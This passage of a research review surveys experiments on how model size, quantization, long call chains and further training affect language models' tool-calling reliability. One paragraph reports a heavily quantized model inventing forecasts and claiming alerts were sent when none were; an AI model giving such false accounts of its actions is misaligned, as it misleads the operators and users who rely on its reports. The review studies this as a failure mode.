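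In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested how compression to fewer bits per parameter affects Bielik, an 11B-parameter Polish model, and a 7B version that its developers made by removing parts of the larger model and training the rest to imitate it. The 67 tasks combined Polish requests with English schemas for weather tools. At 8 bits per parameter, the 11B model completed 81% of the tasks and the 7B model 45%. Both held up reasonably well down to 3 bits but collapsed at 2 bits, where the 11B model completed 3 tasks and the 7B model 10. A model from an unrelated family also collapsed at 2 bits.

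The 11B and 7B models' scores collapsed similarly, but the models failed in different ways. At 2 bits, the 11B model answered at the first step without calling a tool in 37 of its 64 failures. All but one of these answers gave a temperature or forecast that no tool had produced, or claimed that an alert had been sent when none had, and 15 repeated 7.5°C from an example sentence in the prompt. The 7B model's failures typically went on for several steps. An operator who watched only the success rate would miss that the 11B model was inventing results, which is harder to notice than a model getting stuck.

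Part of the gap between the two sizes at 8 bits came from one formatting error. The harness required each call to have an action field containing `call_tool` and a separate field for the tool's name. In some tasks, the 7B model followed this format for the first two tools but put the third tool's name in the action field. When Prejzner let the harness repair malformed output, the 7B model's score rose from 45% to 57%, while the 11B model's did not change. This small software change therefore removed about a third of the apparent effect of size.

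Prejzner's results also suggest that the 4-bit format Huang, Malwe and Wang used may have caused the drop at 72B in the invoice experiment. The 11B model scored 54% in that format, compared with 72% at 3 bits and 75% at 5 bits. This dip is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and Huang, Malwe and Wang did not run the 72B model at another precision, so the explanation remains a guess.

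### Building a tool or working by hand

In ordinary benchmarks, the developer supplies the tool and often makes it obvious that the model should use it. In *LOMEKWI*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) tested whether models discover a useful tool when nobody points it out. Their main experiment is a text game with 9 to 11 locked doors. Examining a door yields the key to a random door and one of two to four types of shard. The player can keep examining doors until all the keys have turned up, or combine the right two types of shard to build a machine that produces the key to any door.

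They split the chance of winning, S, into parts:

S = C × R × E + G

C (curiosity) is the chance that the player at some point holds the right parts. R (recognition) is the chance of building the machine once the player holds them, and E (efficiency) is the chance of winning after building it. G is the chance of winning without the machine. The equation follows from these definitions because a player can't build the machine without first holding its parts.

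Success, curiosity and efficiency generally rose with model size, but recognition fell. Claude Opus built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku, and Qwen3.5 built it less often at 27B than at 4B. So larger models were more likely to gather the parts but less likely to assemble them. A benchmark that recorded only wins would have shown steady improvement.

The evidence for this trend has gaps. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of Claude models, and the three in the test had different version numbers, so they differed in more than size. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu also left the 2B Qwen3.5 model and all three Qwen2.5 models out of the main figures, because these built the machine too rarely for a useful estimate of efficiency. Recognition therefore does not simply fall from the smallest model upwards. The results also depended heavily on how objects were labelled. Claude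 Opus won 26 of 40 games with the game's usual single letters, but in a trial with random character strings it lost track of what it held and won none of 40.

To isolate recognition, the same researchers gave the model long-division problems and between 4 and 20 tools with meaningless names. In the intended setup, one tool would return the answer and the others would return "no result", but the prompt said only that the tools existed and that the model could call them. The model had no parts to gather and needed no skill to use the right tool. The researchers defined recognition as the chance that the model tried the right tool before submitting an answer. In practice, every tool returned "no result", and the researchers scored each run several times, treating each tool in turn as the right one.

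In Qwen3.5, recognition fell with each increase in model size. The 2B model scored 0.29, the 4B model 0.10, the 9B model 0.05 and the 27B model only 0.02. The pattern was less regular in the older families. Qwen2.5 peaked at 3B with 0.72 and dropped to about 0.15 at 14B and 32B, and Qwen3 peaked at 8B with 0.93 and fell to 0.06 at 32B.

The researchers then told the models that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, without saying which. The largest models began to try the tools again. Qwen3.5's recognition rose from 0.02 to 0.60 at 27B, and its scores now formed a U across model sizes, at 0.42, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.60 from smallest to largest. The researchers' explanation is that the 2B model could rarely do the division and had to rely on the tools, while the 9B model was confident enough to work by hand but often wrong. The 9B model never tried a tool in 80 of 180 runs. The 27B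 model was the best at division and also tried the most tools, apparently as a low-effort precaution. The researchers base this explanation on counts of tool calls and sample transcripts, and they did not vary the models' confidence directly. Qwen2.5's recognition also dipped at the middle sizes and recovered, while recognition stayed high in the larger Qwen3 models.

### When skipping the tool is reasonable

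A model that can solve a problem itself may be right not to call an unexplained tool. The prompt included an instruction to be efficient because of a strict token budget, and each tool was described only as something that might or might not help. Without the hint, Qwen3.5 at 27B solved 157 of the 180 division problems without calling a tool, and the family's overall success rose from 46% at 2B to 88% at 27B while recognition fell almost to zero. Recognition counts every problem solved without a tool as a miss, so the 27B model's low score mostly reflects good arithmetic.

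Qwen3 at 32B rarely tried the tools even though it solved none of the problems by hand, so its overall success collapsed along with its recognition. It used the tools readily once it had the hint, so it evidently could use them but chose badly when to do so. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues call this poor calibration, meaning that a model's decision to work without tools does not match its real chance of succeeding.

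The door game also counts against the larger models, because building was the better strategy there. With 10 doors and 4 types of shard, searching takes about 39 actions on average and building takes at most about 32. The player has 47 actions, and searching finds all the keys within that limit only about 81% of the time. The models could not have made this comparison, because they did not know that a machine existed. But a capable player would probably have experimented, since the instructions listed combining objects as a possible action and trying every pair of the 4 shard types takes at most 6 actions.

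How much a model loses by skipping a tool also depends on its size. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) measured how well Qwen3 models could find the function to change in a codebase, with text search alone and with extra tools for following the code's structure. The extra tools raised accuracy from 11% to 21% at 4B, but only from 29% to 31% at 32B. Because a 32B model would lose very little by skipping them, tests that count every unused tool as an error will tend to exaggerate the faults of larger models.

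### What falls with size, what levels off and what reverses

As models grow, errors that come from misunderstanding the task or its context fall most clearly. These include failing to start a call and ignoring what a tool returns. *ToolFailBench* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 ignored tool results in 30% of cases at 8B and 11% at 70B, while Qwen2.5 did so in 5% at 7B and 2% at 72B. *GenesisFunc* (2026) also found that Qwen3's scores on the Berkeley leaderboard rose steadily from 4B to 32B, both before and after special training.

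Accuracy on simple calls levels off as models grow, partly because there is little left to gain. In *OpenVLHarness* (2026), a test of five models on questions about images, fewer than 1% of calls returned a tool error for any model, large or small. However, errors can keep falling even when accuracy gains shrink. *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025) tested a family of Bulgarian models that scored 50% at 2.6B parameters, 78% at 9B and 87% at 27B. Going from 9B to 27B added less than a third as many points as going from 2.6B to 9B, but it cut the error rate from 22% to 13%, which matters a good deal on a long task.

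Wrong argument values are harder to eliminate. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, ran 18 open models with between 1B and 70B parameters on 750 questions from the Berkeley leaderboard, and most of them still produced wrong values and wrong types. But mistakes were easier to detect in larger models. Yeats and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a call was wrong. For most models, it ranked a random wrong call as more likely to be wrong than a random right one more than 80% of the time, and it did about 6 percentage points better for 70B models than for models of about 8B. A harness might use this signal to catch silent errors and have the model try again.

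How often a model makes unnecessary calls depends more on its family than on its size. *ToolFailBench* (2026) gave models tasks that needed no tool, and Llama 3.1 called one anyway 98% of the time at 8B and 78% at 70B. Qwen2.5 made no unnecessary calls at 7B or 72B. However, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 59% for declining unsuitable requests in AuditKIT's comparison, so the result also depends on how strongly a request suggests a call.

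Only the willingness to try or build an unexplained tool clearly declined as models got larger, and adding one sentence to the prompt restored much of it in the division test. This suggests that the decline reflects a habit, which training or a better prompt might change, rather than a missing ability.

None of these results amounts to a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error rate from its size. Scaling laws are usually power laws, in which each doubling of size divides the error rate by the same factor. With so few sizes tested, the forecast depends on which results the power law is fitted to. Fitted to the 3B and 7B invoice results, it predicts failure rates of 24% at 14B and 12% at 32B, but the actual rates were 3.4% and zero. Fitted to the 7B and 14B results, it predicts a failure rate of about 0.01% at 72B, but the actual rate was 5%.

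Pooling model families gives more data points but also adds differences in training data and post-training. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) fitted accuracy to the logarithm of parameter count for nine models of known size. Size accounted for 68% of the variation in accuracy, but only 43% when each model's accuracy was predicted from a fit to the other eight. Even within a family, a larger model trained on the same text uses more training compute, so the separate effect of parameter count remains unknown.

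A usable law would need many model sizes with matched training and far more test calls per size. For example, the 32B model failed none of the 1,980 invoice tasks, but even if all the tasks had been independent, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.15%, or roughly one task in 660.

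## Experiments on long chains of calls across model sizes

An error rate measured on single calls predicts success on a long task only if the model is as accurate at its hundredth call as at its first. In experiments on long chains, accuracy usually falls as the chain gets longer. Larger models avoid some causes of this decline but not others.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure how long a model can carry out a plan, separately from whether it can make one. They put a dictionary of 100 five-letter words in the prompt and gave each word a random whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. Looking up a word stands in for calling a tool. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies to those two words are 88 and 57. The sequence of words is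 the plan and the dictionary holds all the necessary knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

The experiments covered Qwen3 at 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B and Google's Gemma 3 at 4B, 12B and 27B. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. All except the two 4B models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. An agent with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would have about the same failure rate by that point.

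Larger models lasted for more turns in both families, and the gains did not appear to shrink with size. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. A single-turn test would have shown almost no difference between the 8B and 32B models, which confirms that short tests can hide a benefit of size.

The benefit of a larger model is not obvious, since the task needs no extra knowledge. Models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. The errors came from doing both while keeping a running total. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model may contain redundant circuits that average out each other's errors. They tried to imitate this by sampling several answers from Gemma 3 12B and taking a majority vote, but that helped only slightly. Voting worked far better in the Towers of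 Hanoi experiment, perhaps because the model there never had to read a long record of its own answers.

A few of the errors were not arithmetic errors. Qwen3-8B often wrote a calculation such as "39 + 51 = 90" where only the total belonged, and Sinha and colleagues counted this as a mistake because they had forbidden the model to show its working.

### Errors in the context

A wrong total makes every later total wrong too, even if the model adds correctly from then on. Sinha and colleagues therefore also scored each turn against the model's own previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell over the run. The cause could be the growing length of the context or the errors in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's past answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100.

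Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. The drop was smaller in larger models, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the number of errors in the history increased, even in these three models. A model errs more often when its context contains its own earlier errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. They compare it to the way a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. A history full of mistakes is also a pattern, and a model trained to predict the next word tends to continue it.

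The paper claims in one caption that size increases self-conditioning, but in the text it claims only that size does not reduce it. The weaker claim is safer, because larger models start from a higher accuracy on a clean history, so their accuracy has further to fall. In ordinary use, a larger model also makes fewer mistakes. With an error rate of 1%, it would have about one wrong answer in its context at turn 100, far fewer than in the experiment's more extreme histories.

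Larger models can also be more likely to carry a mistake through to their final answer. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four letters in numbered boxes through up to 24 swaps and write down the arrangement after each one. Xin then replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one. Qwen3's final answer followed from the wrong arrangement in 16% to 18% of cases at 0.6B and in 97% to 100% at 14B. No model returned to the correct arrangement more than 6% of the time, although the starting position and all the swaps were still in the prompt. From 4B upwards, post-training made almost no difference.

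Xin's larger models applied the later swaps correctly to the wrong arrangement, which would count as success under the lenient measure of Sinha and colleagues. So an error in the context can make a model less accurate at later steps, or the model can perform those steps correctly and still end with the wrong value. Neither experiment involved tools, which might have returned an error message.

### Models trained to think

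Qwen3 also has a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each answer. Its developers trained this behaviour with rewards. In thinking mode, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed level regardless of what share of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reward training may have made the model aim for a correct answer rather than a likely continuation. Or the model may treat each turn independently because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which reduces those turns' influence. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which fits both explanations.

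Other tests narrow the question only slightly. Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when Sinha and colleagues showed it only the most recent turns, so hiding old errors helps even without extra training. Asking Gemma 3 to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning. But Gemma 3 had no thinking mode comparable to Qwen3's, and its old reasoning had to stay in the context because it stopped reasoning when they removed it. The test therefore cannot show which of these two differences from the Qwen3 test matters. Telling the models to check the previous total before continuing helped Gemma 3 early on, but the checks soon filled its context. It hardly helped Qwen3's thinking models, which sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

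Thinking, a form of inference compute, mattered far more than parameter count in one version of the task. Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words in a single turn and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, managed at most six words. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of V3, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Even with reasoning allowed, size still helped the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, whose larger versions again lasted longer at ten words per turn.

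The running sum is only a proxy for tool use. The model never chooses a function, fills in a schema or receives an error message, and it cannot undo a mistake. To look for self-conditioning in real agents, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) resembled self-conditioning, mostly because the agent kept repeating a mistake. This is weak evidence, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it keeps meeting the same difficulty.

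### Clean and self-made histories of tool calls

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, made a similar comparison with actual tool calls. Each of their tools takes a number and returns another, calculated with constants that the model never sees. The model must pass each result to the next tool, and a rule based on whether the number is odd or even determines which tool that is. One wrong choice therefore leads to a wrong number, which may change the right choice at the next step. The researchers measured accuracy once with a history of correct calls and once with the model's own history. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

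| Calls in the chain | Accuracy with a clean history | Accuracy with its own history | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% | 15% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 39% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% | 69% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% | 68% |

Most of the 69% loss comes from the scoring, not from self-conditioning. Suppose the correct chain has reached 412, an even number, but the model chose a wrong tool earlier and has 731. The rule now requires the tool for odd numbers, with 731 as its argument. If the model makes that call, exact-match scoring still marks it wrong, because the reference answer is the tool for even numbers with 412. The model cannot work out 412 without the hidden constants.

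After a first error, a model could match the reference again only by luck. Noorain and colleagues found that none of the 869 calls that followed an error counted as correct. A model that corrected itself a fifth of the time would have scored the same as one that never did. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to estimate how much an error harms later steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates for two models were 0.92 and 0.73, although the scoring rule had already fixed the value at exactly 1. The usual diagnostic checks showed no problem.

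Under exact-match scoring, a call counts only if all the earlier calls were right, so the pⁿ formula in effect applies again. With a constant accuracy of 57.2% per call, the average score over six calls would be 21.5%, a relative loss of 62%, even if earlier errors had no effect on the model's later behaviour. The measured loss was only slightly larger.

To measure the real effect, Noorain and colleagues rescored the saved answers, giving credit for any call that continued correctly from the number the model was actually working from. By this measure, an earlier error reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 15%, with an uncertainty interval from 2% to 27%. The reduction was 32% for a second model, ALLaM 7B, but ALLaM tended to apply the odd-even rule backwards, so it was hardly doing the task. Self-conditioning therefore seems to occur in tool calls too, but the effect is much smaller than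 the table suggests. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) likewise found that later wrong answers in a chain of sums were often consistent with an earlier wrong value, so the agent was still following the procedure.

The experiment cannot show whether size helps, and Noorain and colleagues draw no conclusion about it. Their larger models made too few errors, with Qwen3.6-27B making none in 298 steps. Llama 3.3 70B lost 19% of its accuracy on chains of six calls, but it attempted only 12 such chains. It had seemed immune on chains of four calls because six of its seven errors came at the last call, where they could not affect later ones. The researchers also planned to compare two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the smaller one reached a free service's daily usage limit before it finished a single task.

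### The length at which a larger model uses less energy

Siraj and Barbati avoided the scoring problem by counting only the steps before the first mistake. They tested 15 open models with 0.6B to 27B parameters on two kinds of 150-step conversation. In the order task, the agent keeps the running total of a customer's order. In the tools task, a customer with five orders asks for one change at a time, and the agent must answer with the one correct call. To "refund every vase in order H9", it has to know how many vases the order contains at that point. The tools reply only "ok", so the agent has to keep track of the orders itself.

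| Family | Accuracy per step in the tools task |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 83.5% (0.6B), 91.5% (1.7B), 94.8% (8B), 96.9% (14B) |
| Gemma 3 | 77.3% (1B), 93.1% (4B), 97.1% (12B) |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 84.0% (1B), 93.0% (3B), 95.3% (8B) |
| Ministral 3 | 95.1% (3B), 97.0% (8B), 97.8% (14B) |

Accuracy rose with size in every family. Qwen3.8-27B was the most accurate model at 98.8%, or about one error in 80 steps, though it belongs to a newer generation than the other Qwen models. In the order task, it made about one error in 2,000 steps.

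Size predicted accuracy less well across model families. The 3B Ministral 3 was about as accurate as the 8B Qwen3. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tested 24 models on live tool servers, found a similar pattern, with one 4B model beating every 7B or 8B model. Average accuracy across the 24 models fell from 39% on chains of one or two tools to 13% on chains of five or more.

In the order task, several mid-sized models made their first mistake later than a constant error rate would predict, which means their error rate rose during the conversation. Self-conditioning cannot explain a rise before the first mistake. Context length is a likelier cause, consistent with what Sinha and colleagues found for error-free histories.

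Siraj and Barbati mainly wanted to know when a larger model saves energy. A small model uses less energy per step but has to repeat more failed tasks. If a step uses energy e and succeeds with probability p, and the agent repeats the whole task of n steps until it succeeds, each completed task uses about ne/pⁿ. The larger model is the more economical choice beyond the length

n* = ln(e_large / e_small) / ln(p_large / p_small)

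In the tools task, Qwen3 1.7B used 23 joules per step and Qwen3.8-27B used 199. With their measured accuracies, the formula gives 28 steps.

| Task | Smaller model | Larger model | Predicted crossover | Observed crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3.8-27B | 28 steps | 24 steps |
| Tools | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen3.8-27B | 55 steps | 49 steps |
| Order | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | 107 steps | 94 steps |
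| Order | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3.8-27B | 612 steps | none within 150 |

In the tools task, the most economical model was a 1B model for up to 4 steps, Qwen3 1.7B for up to about 20, the two smaller Ministral models for up to 50 or 60, and the 27B model beyond that. In the easier order task, a 3B model was the best choice from 3 steps to about 100, and the 27B model was never the best choice. The benefit of size therefore depends heavily on the difficulty of each step, as well as on the number of steps.

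These lengths assume that something detects each failure and that a failed attempt does no damage. None of the 15 models could handle more than about nine steps of the tools task with a 90% chance of succeeding on the first attempt. The comparison covers only the graphics card's energy use, not the price of a commercial service. Siraj and Barbati ran each model only 15 times per task and tested their predictions on the same runs that supplied the accuracies, so the close match shows that the formula fits these data, not that it can predict new results.

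### A claim of collapse within sixteen steps

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Shubhra Mittal, an engineer at Microsoft AI, draws the much bleaker conclusion that agents of any size collapse within 16 steps. In the study's one task with real tool calls, the agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. The table shows success rates for two pairs of models, each pair from one developer.

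| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |

The larger models did much better at 4 and 8 links, but the advantage disappeared at 16. Qwen2.5-7B's results make little sense as a measure of ability, because an agent that can follow 16 links can also follow 4. All the rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 attempts, too few to measure small differences. The harness may also have contributed to these results, since in 21% of the study's runs it could not parse some of the output as a valid action.

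In the study, reliability had a correlation of 0.36 with the logarithm of model size, so size accounts for only about 13% of the variation. The correlation is based on just six open models from different families, so it is weak evidence of what happens when one family grows. Most of the nine models in the study date from 2024, and several, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or inexpensive even then.

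Mittal's projections for longer tasks are inconsistent. They start from a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and give a success rate of 0.42 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100. But 0.61⁸ is about 0.02, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. A success rate of 0.42 over 8 steps would require a per-step reliability of about 0.90, and 0.24 over 100 steps would require 0.986. Averaging separate projections for each model and task could produce numbers like these, because the most reliable combinations would dominate at long lengths, but the paper doesn't describe such a calculation, so the projections are not usable as they stand.

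Mittal also found that shortening the agent's history made success fall faster with task length, whereas Gemma 3 lasted longer on the running sum when its history was shortened. This may be because a running sum needs only the latest total, while some of Mittal's tasks involve several account balances or a variable set many steps earlier. Mittal's agent received a record of the current state but could no longer see its own earlier work. Shortening the history can remove old errors, but also information the agent still needs.

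### Values that are unknown or wrong

Keeping track of values is also the main difficulty in FuncBenchGen. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to generate tasks that no model could have seen in training. Each task has a set of functions with random names, some of which need the output of others. The model has to use the schemas to work out the order of calls. If it passes a wrong value, the function returns a random wrong number without an error message.

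GPT-5 solved 72.5% of the tasks requiring 5 calls, 38.2% of those requiring 10 and 15.0% of those requiring 20. GPT-5-mini solved 16.0%, 7.6% and 4.2%. This suggests that size helps, but OpenAI publishes neither model's parameter count. Google's models show a less consistent pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead of the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash at 5 calls but slightly behind it at 20.

A schema can detect hardly any of the errors. Calls to functions that did not exist made up at most 2.4% of any model's errors, and calls with the wrong number of inputs at most 0.9%. Depending on the model, 67% to 81% of errors were calls that needed a value the model had not yet obtained. Nearly all the rest used a wrong value for something already established. In one run, GPT-5 obtained the right value with its fifth call, but four calls later it used the output of an irrelevant function instead.

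Maekawa and colleagues then changed the functions so that each also returned a list of all the values found so far. The list added no new information, but it raised GPT-5's success rate on five-call tasks with distracting functions from 62.5% to 81.3%. This means some of GPT-5's earlier failures came from not using values that were already in its context. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 235B Qwen3 model gained little or nothing.

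The number of calls mattered less than how they depended on each other. Among tasks that required ten calls, GPT-5 solved almost 90% when the dependencies were only one level deep, and fewer than 30% when they were four to eight levels deep. The pⁿ formula would predict the same success rate for both if every call were equally hard. Deep chains don't always reduce accuracy, however. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found that most of 16 open models stayed accurate through 128 simple logical deductions in a row, a task that didn't require them to keep track of a changing total or account.

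Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, investigated which skill long tasks demand most, using simple games in which a program can always calculate the best move. In one game, the agent deletes items from a list by their position, and each deletion shifts the positions of the items after it. Qwen3 models between 4B and 32B usually chose a good move at any single step but often failed the game. Telling the model what to do next helped consistently. The benefit of stating the current position or removing old history varied with the game and the model's size, so no single aid made up for a model's small size.

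Newer models still lose accuracy as chains grow, though the strongest do so gradually. *CodeWalk* (2026) asked models to work out how a program's running time grows with its input, using programs built from up to ten parts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 68.8% on one part to 35.0% on ten, and Kimi K3 from 63.8% to 38.8%. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 53.8% to 3.8% when a second part was added, almost always because it ran out of time before giving an answer. The task involves no tools and the three models differ in more than size, but the result shows that a small model can fail on a longer task by running out of time as well as by making mistakes.

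### Long tasks on real websites

Microsoft's Fara-1.5 agents operate a web browser from screenshots, and every click or keystroke is a tool call. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (*Fara-1.5*, 2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on the same examples, which makes their study one of the better-controlled comparisons of model size on realistic tasks.

| Benchmark | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 80.8% | 86.6% | 89.3% |
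| Online-Mind2Web | 57.3% | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| WebTailBench, correct intermediate steps | 60.3% | 64.5% | 72.9% |
| WebTailBench, correct final result | 27.4% | 32.3% | 40.2% |

Success rose with model size on every benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, which covers 136 popular websites, the 27B model failed about a third less often than the 4B model. But at every size, success fell as runs became longer, and it fell more steeply on the harder benchmarks.

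This decline does not prove that errors accumulate, because Awadallah and colleagues grouped runs by the number of steps the agent took, not the number the task required. Hard tasks tend to take more steps, and an agent that is stuck keeps clicking, so long runs would fail more often even if the error rate per step never changed. Grouping runs this way can also hide a decline. In *ToolMATH* (2026), GPT-5's success stayed near 100% however many tool calls it made, apparently because it directly solved problems that would otherwise have needed a long chain of calls. Experiments that fix the length in advance, as Siraj and Barbati's did, avoid both problems.

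The larger Fara models also took fewer steps on average. At 98% accuracy per step, cutting a task from 30 steps to 20 would raise the chance of an error-free run from 55% to 67%. A larger model can therefore be more reliable because it takes fewer steps, even if it is no more accurate at each one.

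## Experiments that train models to make correct calls

Instead of choosing a larger model, a developer can train the existing one further on examples of tool calls. Experiments on this approach test the same model before and after the extra training. The starting model usually has some tool training already. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) note in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* that the developers of leading open models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 trained them partly on tools that other language models had invented. "Untuned" therefore means only that a model has not had the extra training being tested.

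### Writing and filtering example calls

Real conversations that involve tool calls are scarce and expensive to label, so researchers use language models to write synthetic ones. *GenesisFunc*, from a team at Alibaba, began with 1,000 tool schemas from the Berkeley leaderboard. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played both the user and the assistant. Other instances of Gemini picked the tools for each conversation, added unsuitable ones as distractors, steered the dialogue away from scenarios already used, and chose the best of four drafts at each step. The model made up the tool results without running any tools.

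A program then checked each call against its schema for missing arguments, invented names and badly formatted values. GPT-4o judged whether the call did what the user had asked, and people reviewed the roughly 5% of dialogues that these checks flagged. More than 80% of the errors left after the automatic checks were in the arguments. The final dataset had 4,500 dialogues, and training an 8B model on it took about half an hour on one graphics card.

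| Model | Berkeley, developers' questions | Berkeley, users' questions | API-Bank | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 88.6% | 77.8% | 55.6% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 93.3% | 83.8% | 64.8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 89.9% | 81.1% | not reported | not reported |

Tuning removed 41% of the 8B model's errors on the developers' questions and 27% on the users' questions. Moving to the untuned 32B model would have removed only 11% and 15%. The training data contained none of the leaderboard's questions but used its schemas, which gave the tuned model an advantage. The tuned model also improved on API-Bank and ACEBench, which have their own tools. Adding ACEBench's schemas to the training set raised its score there further, to 81.9%. About 70% of the total gain on ACEBench had therefore come from practice with other tools.

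The team repeated the training with Qwen3 at 4B, 14B and 32B, and the tuned model scored higher than the untuned one at every size. The team concludes that training adds to the benefit of size without changing how accuracy scales. But the untuned 8B and 32B models are only 1.3 points apart on the developers' questions and 3.3 on the users', so a change in how accuracy scales would be hard to detect with these tests.

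### Learning from a larger model

Sizes differ more in the experiments of Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, who trained Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B to imitate an 8B model. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the training text supplies one correct token at each position. In *distillation*, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to many possible tokens. If the teacher gives "economy" a probability of 90% and "basic_economy" 9%, the student also learns which mistake is close to being right. For the teacher's 100 likeliest tokens v at each position, the student minimises

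Σ P_teacher(v) · log( P_teacher(v) / P_student(v) )

Ni and colleagues added a penalty for tokens that are among the student model's 100 most likely but not among the teacher model's. They then trained the student further with rewards.

| Qwen3 size | ACEBench, before and after | Berkeley v3, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 27.2 → 53.0 | 47.3 → 51.7 |
| 1.7B | 51.6 → 60.9 | 54.7 → 56.1 |
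| 4B | 71.8 → 74.1 | 63.4 → 65.2 |
| 8B, untuned | 72.9 | 66.3 |

On ACEBench, training removed 35% of the errors at 0.6B, 19% at 1.7B and 8% at 4B, so it narrowed the gap between the smaller and larger models. One likely reason for the small gain at 4B is that the 8B teacher itself scored 72.7, which left the 4B student little to learn from it.

Training closed 56% of the gap between the 0.6B and 8B Qwen3 models on ACEBench and 23% on the Berkeley leaderboard. On the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, the 0.6B model improved only from 1.9% to 7.0%. Its 53.0 on ACEBench beats the 46.6 of Llama 3.1 8B, a model 13 times its size, but Llama 3.1 is older, so Qwen3-8B is a fairer comparison.

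The score of 53.0 also comes from the best of seven settings that Ni and colleagues tried. The other six scored between 47.8 and 52.2. Standard distillation followed by the same reward training reached 50.0, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the added penalty.

### Giving credit for part of a call

In the usual form of reward training for tool calls, the model writes several answers to the same request and a program scores each one. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that request. This often happens when a weak model is trained with an all-or-nothing reward, because all its answers may be wrong.

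Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, therefore proposed scoring the parts of a call separately. As *ToolSample* (2025) sets out the formula, the total reward is

R = R_format + scaled(R_name + R_key + R_value)

R_format is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 otherwise. R_name is the number of tool names that appear in both the model's answer and the reference, divided by the number that appear in either. R_key scores the argument names, and R_value counts the correct values. The scaling maps the sum of R_name, R_key and R_value to a range from −3 to 3, so adding R_format gives a maximum total of 4.

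Suppose the airline agent from the opening example writes 28 May where the traveller wanted the 27th. The call earns 1 point for the right tool, 1 for getting all four argument names right, and 3 for the three correct values. That makes 5 out of 6, which scales to 2, and the format adds 1 for a total of 3. *GenesisFunc* uses a simpler reward, with 1 point for format and up to 3 for content, 2 of which are for the right tool and at least one right argument. Ni and colleagues' reward is the average similarity of the arguments.

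| Model's output | All or nothing | ToolRL | *GenesisFunc* | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact call | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong date | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| A different existing tool | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Unreadable output | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 |

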